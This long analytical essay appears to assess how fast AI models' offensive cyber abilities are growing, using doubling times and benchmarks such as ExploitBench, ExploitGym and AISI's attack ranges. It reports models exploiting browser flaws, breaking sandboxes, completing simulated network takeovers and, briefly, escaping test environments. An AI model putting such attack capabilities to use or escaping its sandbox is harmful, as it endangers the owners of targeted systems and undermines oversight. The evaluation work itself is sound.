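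Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If progress has sped up, the points curve upwards, and a straight line fitted to all of them is too shallow at the recent end. Fitting the line only to later models fixes this but leaves fewer data points, so one unusual release can change the estimated doubling time. In late 2025, a cautious analyst had good reason to prefer the longer history, which gave the slower rate in both cases where researchers calculated the two.

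In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April 2026, two British ministers wrote that AISI "assess that frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", down from every eight months previously (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Treating the revision as a guide to the future, they advised businesses to plan for capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year.

That wording overstates the measurement. The length of the tasks doubles, but a model with twice the horizon isn't twice as good at hacking in any obvious sense. In the invented example, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on a one-hour task from 50% to 67%. Still, the letter shows why AISI's disclaimers have limited effect, since the people it advises have to plan for next year and a published doubling time is easy to plan with.

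### Sixteen minutes, carried forward

A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. At the November doubling time of 8 months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two years. At the February doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 5.9 in one year and 34 in two years.

Over a few months the revision matters much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Six and a half months later, in mid-April 2026, the slower rate gives

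16 × 2^(6.5/8) = 28 minutes,

and the faster one gives

16 × 2^(6.5/4.7) = 42 minutes.

Both figures are rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but they are far below what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved that month.

AISI's suite had six tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. With the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and also completed the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit.

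A horizon has to double 4.9 times to go from 16 minutes to eight hours. That takes 23 months at the faster rate, so an 80% horizon of eight hours would have arrived around August 2027, or around the start of 2029 at the slower rate. If Mythos Preview's horizon was eight hours or more, the model came about 16 months ahead of the faster trend. It was only 7 months ahead on Epoch AI's broader index of cyber benchmarks, which uses different tests and its own trend line.

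However, six tasks are too few to show that the horizon was eight hours. A model that can reliably solve 80% of all tasks of this length would solve all six tasks in a random sample 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A model that can reliably solve only 61% of them would do so 5% of the time. A perfect result on six tasks is therefore good evidence that the 50% horizon is above eight hours, but fairly weak evidence that the 80% horizon is.

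But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the trend and the results. If success falls with task length as in the invented example, a model with an 80% horizon of 42 minutes would solve about 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its probability of solving six out of six would be about 3 in 10,000.

AISI never offered its curve as a forecast, so none of this makes it a bad forecaster. According to the May 2026 post that gives these results, nobody can yet tell whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

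### Which way the weak points push

AISI listed several reasons to doubt its doubling times, and they don't all push in the same direction.

AISI had few models to fit, which could make its estimated doubling time too short or too long. To check, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 7.6 and 5.3 times over a year. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one past model. But like the interval that Pimpale and colleagues put on their Cybench forecast, the check doesn't account for the chance that the next models will be different.

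The shortage of long tasks could also make the estimates too high or too low, because another six tasks might have been harder or easier for AI. The best models are harder to measure because a logistic curve needs some failures to fix the point where success drops off. When a model solves nearly every task, testers can give a rough lower bound for its horizon but have little idea of the upper bound.

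*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI and the software business, follows METR's rule of omitting models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when fitting the trend. This is sensible because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, but it removes the models that would make the line steeper.

Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, because AISI had timed only a few people on the six longest tasks. If experts overestimated the times for long tasks but got the short ones right, the trend would look faster than it is. For example, if tasks near the newest model's horizon take half as long as AISI assumed, the horizon doubled 2.6 times, not 3.6, between o1-preview's release in September 2024 and February 2026. The doubling time would then be about 6.5 months. If experts underestimated the times for long tasks, the real doubling time would be shorter than 4.7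 months. AISI doesn't say which mistake is more likely.

The token cap makes every horizon too short, and because recent models gain the most from larger budgets, it also makes growth look slower than it is. AISI kept the cap, along with a simple scaffold, so that it could compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

I think the 4.7-month doubling time more likely understates than overstates how fast models improved when given a generous budget. The strongest reason for doubt is the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people.

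### The software cross-check

METR's results for software offer some outside support for the fast pace. Using METR's data on models from o1-preview onwards, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. METR wrote its own tasks and timed its own experts, so the fast pace isn't unique to AISI's hacking puzzles.

The two estimates are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and use the same method. If the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, both estimates could be wrong in the same way. Programming and hacking also overlap a good deal. Peters had expected them to improve at similar rates, because larger models and longer reasoning, among other things, improve both.

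Mythos Preview barely changed the software estimate but was far above the trend in hacking. Its gains may have been larger in hacking, or the two comparisons may be too different to tell, since adding one model may not move a fitted line much even when that model is well above the line.

### AI 2027's hacking horizon

Unlike AISI, Dean made a forecast. The "hacking horizon" in AI 2027 was 10 minutes in December 2024, and in April 2025 Dean predicted that it would be 50 minutes in December 2025 and 5 hours in December 2026. These figures imply a doubling every 5.2 months in 2025 and every 4.6 months in 2026, almost exactly the pace that AISI measured in February 2026.

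His curve gets much steeper from 2027 because he assumed AI would greatly speed up AI research. The horizon reaches 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December. By then it is doubling about every two weeks.

The horizon's definition makes it hard to check. It is the length of hacking task, measured by how long a top professional team of five would take, at which an AI can solve half of the tasks at no greater cost than the team. Fifty minutes of the team's time equals anywhere from 50 minutes of one expert's time, if the work can't be split at all, to a little over four hours, if it can be split perfectly. The forecast for December 2026 likewise ranges from 5 to 25 hours for a single expert.

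Dean got his numbers from Cybench. He reasoned that competition puzzles are better specified than most hacking, so a model that solves half of all hacking tasks of a given length should solve nearly all Cybench puzzles of that difficulty. He then divided the puzzle times by five, because competition organisers choose puzzles they know are solvable, while a real team might try about five approaches before one works. A perfect score on Cybench, where the hardest puzzle took 25 hours, therefore corresponds to a horizon of 5 hours.

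By that rule, Claude models reached the 5-hour horizon between February and April 2026, eight to ten months early, when they began to solve every Cybench puzzle Anthropic gave them. This holds only if the few puzzles Anthropic left out did not include the hardest ones.

Direct measurements are less conclusive. On Dean's path, the horizon in February 2026 was about 67 minutes for a team, or 1 to 5.5 hours for one expert. Lyptus's 3.2 hours is in the middle of that range. Two months later, the range was roughly 1.5 to 7.5 hours, and Mythos Preview was solving longer tasks. But those tasks were known to be solvable. Dividing by Dean's factor of five to adjust for this reduces an eight-hour task to 1.6 hours, near the bottom of the range. AISI had no tasks long enough to find where Mythos Preview would start to fail, so its true horizon could be much longer.

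### After May 2026

The figures from May 2026 appear to be AISI's latest doubling times. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 70 tasks from the same suite, with five attempts each and the same token cap. It described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps since testing began, but reported average success rates instead of a new trend. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level.

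On 1 December, AISI reported "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", this time based on evidence from a harder cyber range. Estimating a new doubling time would require many more long tasks with reliable human completion times, and each task takes an expert a day or more.

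## Exhausted tests and a jump above the trend in 2026

AISI could not find the upper limit of Mythos Preview's time horizon because the model solved almost every task in the collection. Other testers had the same problem. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit development was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. People therefore argued about the model using tests that the best models could almost completely solve, which made Mythos Preview look less unusual than it was.

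### What a nearly perfect score hides

Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic was still using in April 2026. But *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that on its benchmark of 898 known flaws, Opus 4.6 built working exploits for 15 and Mythos Preview for 157.

A saturated test can also make progress look slower when it is actually speeding up. Suppose a company's best model scores 50%, and its log-odds rise by 2 in the first year. In the second year they rise by another 2 or, if the pace doubles, by 4:

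| Second year | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 50% | 88% | 98.2% |
| Double the pace | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

If the pace doubles in the second year, the score rises by only 12 points that year, compared with 38 in the first. On a chart of percentages, progress would seem to have slowed to a third of its earlier speed. On a 40-puzzle test, the results of a doubled pace and an unchanged one would differ by about 0.6 of a puzzle, so it would be hard to tell from the score which had happened.

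Converting scores to log-odds undoes the flattening, but only if a perfect model would score 100%. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, scores can't exceed 95%, or 2.9 in log-odds. An analyst can correct for this by dividing each score by the ceiling, but then a small error in the ceiling changes the result a lot. A score of 94% becomes 99% if the ceiling is 95%, but 97% if the ceiling is 97%. In log-odds these differ by 1.1, about as much progress as the median forecaster expected on Cybench in all of 2025.

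### Was Mythos Preview better than GPT-5.5?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software that includes up to $100 million in AI usage credits. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that much of the disagreement came from the tests. Many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated. For example, within the usual token limit, only one of AISI's six longest tasks separated them.

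People were also using the name "Mythos Preview" for two different models. Some benchmark results came from an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version that Glasswing members received on 7 April was much stronger. Sceptics and believers could therefore both quote real scores and still disagree.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about hacking ability, because ordinary users of GPT-5.5 could not easily use its skill in building exploits. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters stopped 88% of attempts before it used any tools. In the remaining attempts, it got no further than surveying the target.

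### About fifteen tests on one scale

To get around the exhausted tests, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Most of them measure how well a model can build exploits, and only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. The index is a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works like the item response theory that exam designers use. In the general version, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is

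σ(a · (C − D)).

The analyst chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once. This can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

The invented scores of 98.2% and 99.8% show why this helps. If the test has difficulty 0 and steepness 1, the two models have abilities of 4 and 6. On a test of difficulty 5, they would score 27% and 73%. The easy test barely separates them, so most of the information about the gap between them comes from the harder one.

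Epoch AI found that the best models had improved along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some of the uncertainty is presumably about where the line should be, and moving the line would shift both models together, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't imply that the two models could be equally good.

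The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. Much of the jump comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were new in May 2026 and have results only for fairly recent models. The trend since early 2025 therefore depends mostly on older tests and the jump mostly on newer ones, and a handful of models connect the two sets of tests.

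In SCONE-bench, an Anthropic test, models steal simulated money from flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as having 405 contracts, but it took Mythos Preview's score of 100% from Cheng and colleagues, who used an updated version with only 12. Those 12 were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, but solving them is much weaker evidence than solving 405 would be.

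Anthropic reports the SCONE-bench result in dollars, but this measure also has a ceiling. Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model, mainly because it was the only one to exploit every contract. The amount that Anthropic's best models could steal had been doubling every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months since. Now that one model has exploited all 12 contracts, later models have little room to improve except by taking more money from each, so if the doubling stops on this set, the reason may be that there is no money left to take.

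By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend line, and Epoch AI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and the Mythos models looked like a break in the trend. Two companies now had models above the line, so a one-off success at Anthropic was a less likely explanation for the jump.

The jump also makes it harder to predict when open-weight models, which anyone can download, will catch up. AISI and Irregular rated one such model, GLM 5.2, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Those two models had come out four to seven months earlier. Adding that lag to Mythos Preview's release date gives a sound forecast only if open-weight developers can reproduce the jump as easily as they reproduced ordinary progress.

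### ExploitBench, a ladder of 16 capabilities

A pass-or-fail test can't show whether a failed model was close. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and other browsers. V8 is a demanding target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws.

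The model gets a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, with one tool call per turn. Lee and Brumley capped turns because a cap on cost would disadvantage models with higher prices, and a cap on time would disadvantage those with slow servers. Programs do all the grading. For example, they hide a new random secret in each run and check whether the exploit can read it, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

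V8's main defence here is its sandbox, which walls off the memory a web page can use. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts. The last row covers the final step of the top tier.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
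| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by the first row alone, all four models look equally good. In the second row, which roughly corresponds to the older tests that asked only for a crash, Mythos Preview has a moderate lead. In the last row, its lead is 18 successes to none.

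The other models stalled with widely varying amounts of their budget left, so running out of turns doesn't fully explain their failures. GPT-5.5 did slightly better in a different harness, OpenAI's own programming tool, where it completed one full exploit. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. It also produced an exploit using a method that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

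All of this concerns known flaws. The model can see from the patch where to look, so ExploitBench measures exploit development and provides almost no evidence about vulnerability discovery.

### ExploitGym and its unknown ceiling

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. Mythos Preview's lead looks much smaller here. It succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on Linux, by 22 to 12. Only Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions.

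Different defences explain at least part of the contrast with ExploitBench. ExploitGym's main results come from runs with the standard protections off, whereas ExploitBench keeps V8's sandbox on. Wang and colleagues repeated every successful attempt with the protections on:

| Flaws exploited | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
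| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

On V8, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from 38–27 to 17–3, much closer to the ExploitBench result. Its advantage therefore depends on the target and its defences, and it did no better than GPT-5.5 on Linux.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of them can probably be exploited with the protections off. At the middle of that range, about 584 tasks would be solvable. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 27% of those tasks and 17% of the full set. Epoch AI found that its index hardly changed for any assumed ceiling of 50% or more. The exact ceiling will matter more as scores approach it.

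The time limit also kept scores down. When Wang and colleagues extended it to six hours, Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end, while Opus 4.6 had levelled off at about 15 within the first half hour. Opus 4.7, a newer model, solved only seven in its two hours because it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. A forecaster with scores only for Anthropic's publicly available models would have seen a decline from 15 to 7 and missed the 157 that Mythos Preview solved.

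### FrontierCyber and real systems

Both new benchmarks use flaws that people have already found, so the models' training data may describe them. The testing company Irregular tried to avoid this by testing models on real products under controlled conditions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on phones, databases, browsers and other current systems. For example, an agent might have to get a file off a phone, starting from an app that has no special permissions. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or suggest a route, and the agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden flag.

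This makes the test more realistic but also harder to interpret. The designers can't know how difficult a challenge is, or even that a solution exists. They estimate the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system and how thoroughly experts have already checked it, then sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. These estimates are forecasts too, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results that test them:

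| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are evidently a poor guide to difficulty for models within that range. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, but a model that can solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

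FrontierCyber is also of limited use for fitting a trend. A challenge may become harder or easier from month to month as manufacturers fix flaws and researchers publish new ones. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time. This makes the comparison between Sol and Astra fair, but a forecaster can't simply add next year's score to the same chart.

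### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The table combines results from its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI ran its own tests without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | Exploit 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
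| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real systems | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 27% | 59% |

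The perfect score came less than four months after Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench, whereas Cybench had lasted about eighteen months. OpenAI's scoring gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. Astra therefore succeeded at least once on each of the 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI suspected that Astra had benefited from remembering flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different one from the following year and used that to run its own code. To test Astra without this help, OpenAI built the second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39% on it.

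The drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to memory, because the two scores measure different things. The original test requires only one success in five attempts. The 39% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. A model that succeeded 39% of the time on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). Real gains from repetition are smaller, but the scoring rule could still account for a large part of the difference. The rebuilt version also includes official releases of Chrome, which may be harder targets than V8 alone, and OpenAI says that some of its 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully.

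Sol's 5.5% is also misleadingly low. According to OpenAI, the 300-turn limit held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra was between three and seven times as successful as Sol on new flaws, depending on which figure is used. Lee and Brumley set a turn limit to make comparisons fair, but it penalised a model that needed many turns to reach the same result.

Astra's lead over Sol varies widely from test to test. In log-odds, it was 0.4 on SEC-bench Pro, 0.5 on ExploitGym and 1.2 on FrontierCyber. The lead on ExploitGym is small partly because of the test's ceiling. If the highest achievable score is 65%, Astra had already solved about two thirds of what was possible, and the lead grows to 0.8. The effect of a ceiling is clearer in Irregular's collection of short, well-defined tasks, where Astra rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and could go no higher,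 while its score on FrontierCyber more than doubled.

In the browser and operating-system tests behind OpenAI's critical rating, experts could supervise Astra but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

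Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets and test conditions differed. OpenAI let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 copies of itself, while Irregular ran its tests without internet access. If Irregular's set-up was more restrictive overall, its result is another lower bound on hacking ability.

Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months, so late November 2026 at the earliest. Astra's abilities passed that level in September, and OpenAI planned to offer it to all paying users within days. But the public version refuses to write exploits, so the skill that worried Anthropic did not become widely available with the model.

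Anthropic's newer models improved by smaller steps. In OpenAI's comparison on ExploitGym, Mythos 5, released in June, scored 28.4%, and Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 30.4%. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded its predecessor across the company's internal hacking tests. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model was better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from test environments.

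### Did the models get better at finding flaws?

The case for a jump is much stronger for exploit development than for vulnerability discovery. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Researchers have since begun to fill that gap with benchmarks such as *CyberGym-E2E*, which tests the whole sequence from finding a flaw to demonstrating and repairing it. For the spring of 2026, though, most of the evidence on discovery comes from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software.

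Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in their products. In April the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262% above. These counts probably understate the rise, because a flaw may enter the public record long after someone finds it.

Some of the companies were impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks.

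But spending had risen too. Glasswing gave companies a large budget for searching their code, and OpenAI had a similar programme. The 3.6-fold rise in flaws found could come entirely from bigger budgets. Without knowing what these organisations spent on such searches in 2025, nobody can say how much of the rise came from better models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The startup AISLE reports that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, especially if the model is looking at the right piece of code.

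Mythos Preview was less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reported five problems, of which four were false alarms and one was a real flaw of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues to a "higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. That is plausible, since curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and its maintainers had used several AI scanners. But curl may also have become a saturated test, because earlier tools had removed so many flaws that even a far better model would have found little. The single finding could also mean that many flaws remained and Mythos Preview was not good enough to find them.

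Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws but not clearly far ahead of earlier models on the same budget. Its main advantage may have been in sorting real flaws from false ones. A model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, so people don't have to. Cloudflare, another Glasswing member, also noticed the low number of false alarms. Better sorting could considerably raise the number of recorded flaws even if the model was only slightly better at spotting them.

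The comparison between Sol and Astra on FrontierCyber avoids some of these difficulties because both models faced the same targets at the same time. Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol missed, including one in a widely used database. Irregular estimated that each of Astra's successes, across all its tests, cost about a third as much as Sol's at the same price per token. A bigger budget cannot explain that result. FrontierCyber is better evidence of improvement in finding flaws than the spring counts, although it also tests exploitation and includes some flaws that were already known.

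## Simulated networks, larger budgets and the Zero Energy result

A break-in takes more than exploiting one flaw, and AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out the other steps too. The best model released by February 2026 got halfway through AISI's 32-step range on average. By the end of November, two newer models had completed a much harder range in every run that finished.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

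AISI built its first two ranges with help from a security company, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The Last Ones covers an attack on a company network, from the first survey to full takeover. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. The designers built a weak path into each range for the models to find.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. Each generation of models did better than the one before on the same token budget.

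The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. The researchers estimate that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work. The step count overstated the model's progress because the ten steps it missed would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for each step it completed.

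Progress on Cooling Tower was much slower. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven, and no run got past three.

The nearly sixfold improvement that the NCSC reported in March 2026 almost certainly comes from these results, since 9.8 is 5.8 times 1.7. At that pace, a model would have completed a full attack by about the autumn, but Mythos Preview completed one in April.

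### Ten million tokens and a hundred million

Folkerts and colleagues also varied the token budget. They found that performance rose log-linearly, which means that multiplying the budget by a fixed factor adds about the same number of steps each time:

average steps = a + b · log₁₀(tokens).

Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the number of steps by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no particular skill to get this improvement, only money for more tokens.

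Opus 4.6 seems to be the model that gained the most, since 59% more than its 10-million-token average of 9.8 steps is 15.6, and AISI gives its average with 100 million tokens as 16. That makes b about 6 for this model. Average scores with 10 million tokens had risen by 8.1 steps in eighteen months, so a tenfold budget added about as many steps as 13 months of new models. The figure falls to about 5 months if we measure progress in ratios, as a doubling time does. Either way, a forecast based on the smaller budget would have started well below what an attacker could achieve by paying for the larger one.

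A larger token budget alone would not have let Opus 4.6 complete the attack, though. If the trend continued, it would need roughly 40 billion tokens per attempt to complete all 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed the whole range several times with a cap of 100 million tokens.

The finding that performance did not level off comes mainly from the newer models. AISI tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only up to 10 million tokens. In AISI's later chart of the same range, as The Decoder describes it, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

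### Larger budgets on single tasks

AISI and Irregular found much the same pattern on individual hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model's context window could hold 50 million tokens, so AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work.

Older models gained something from larger budgets, but those released around November 2025 gained more. The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Earlier models had tended to lose track of their work or repeat a failed approach, so a low cap did little to limit their performance. Testers who kept their old caps were assuming this was still true, which had been reasonable a year before.

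In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. Raising the budget therefore reveals a lot of hidden ability at first, but each further gain takes far more tokens.

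Fifty million tokens cost little. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 CTF tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600 per model. Irregular's harder challenges cost up to about $100 per attempt.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If twenty attempts cost $10 each and five succeed, each success costs $40. As the budget grows, this figure first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. A tester can set the budget near the lowest point.

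The two organisations could not precisely separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolds. They also warn that the pattern may not hold outside hacking, since METR's results suggest that some software tasks do not benefit from very large budgets.

### Why complete attacks arrive suddenly

A model can go from almost never finishing a long attack to finishing routinely while its skill at each step improves only gradually. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p independently of the others, and a single failure ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 steps is p³², and the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p³².

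| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99.5% | 29.5 | 85% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% is a gain of 1.7 in log-odds. Single-attempt scores on Cybench rose by about 2.7 in log-odds a year, and at that pace the gain would take seven or eight months. In that time the model would go from almost never completing the attack to completing it in about half of its attempts. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no progress until shortly before the model began to succeed often.

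Real attacks differ from chains of independent steps, most importantly because agents can retry a step that fails. Allowing one retry per step, as likely to succeed as the first attempt, would raise the 90% chain's success rate from 3% to 72%. Retries use tokens, which helps to explain why larger budgets made such a difference on the ranges.

Retrying a step helps less when the model doesn't know how to do it, because it may fail twenty times for the same reason. A model that succeeds 99.5% of the time at each of 31 steps but only 30% of the time at the remaining one will complete 26% of its attacks. One difficult step can keep the completion rate low for months, and a single new skill can then raise it abruptly.

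The steps in an attack also affect one another. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test built from long attack scenarios, explains that models may do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or deal with errors they caused. For example, an agent that locks an account at step 5 may need that account at step 20. Long attacks are therefore harder than scores on separate tasks suggest.

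### The first complete attacks

| Reported by AISI | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, as many as the best single run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues. The three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

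The simple chain fits these results fairly well. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step and complete attacks about 21% of the time, but it completed none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies almost 98% per step and complete attacks 46% of the time, and it completed three of its ten. Both did slightly worse than the chain predicts, as we would expect if the last steps are harder than the first.

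AISI said the model showed continued improvement on CTF tasks and significant improvement on the ranges. The model solved 73% of expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower with ordinary office computers, so the attempt is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

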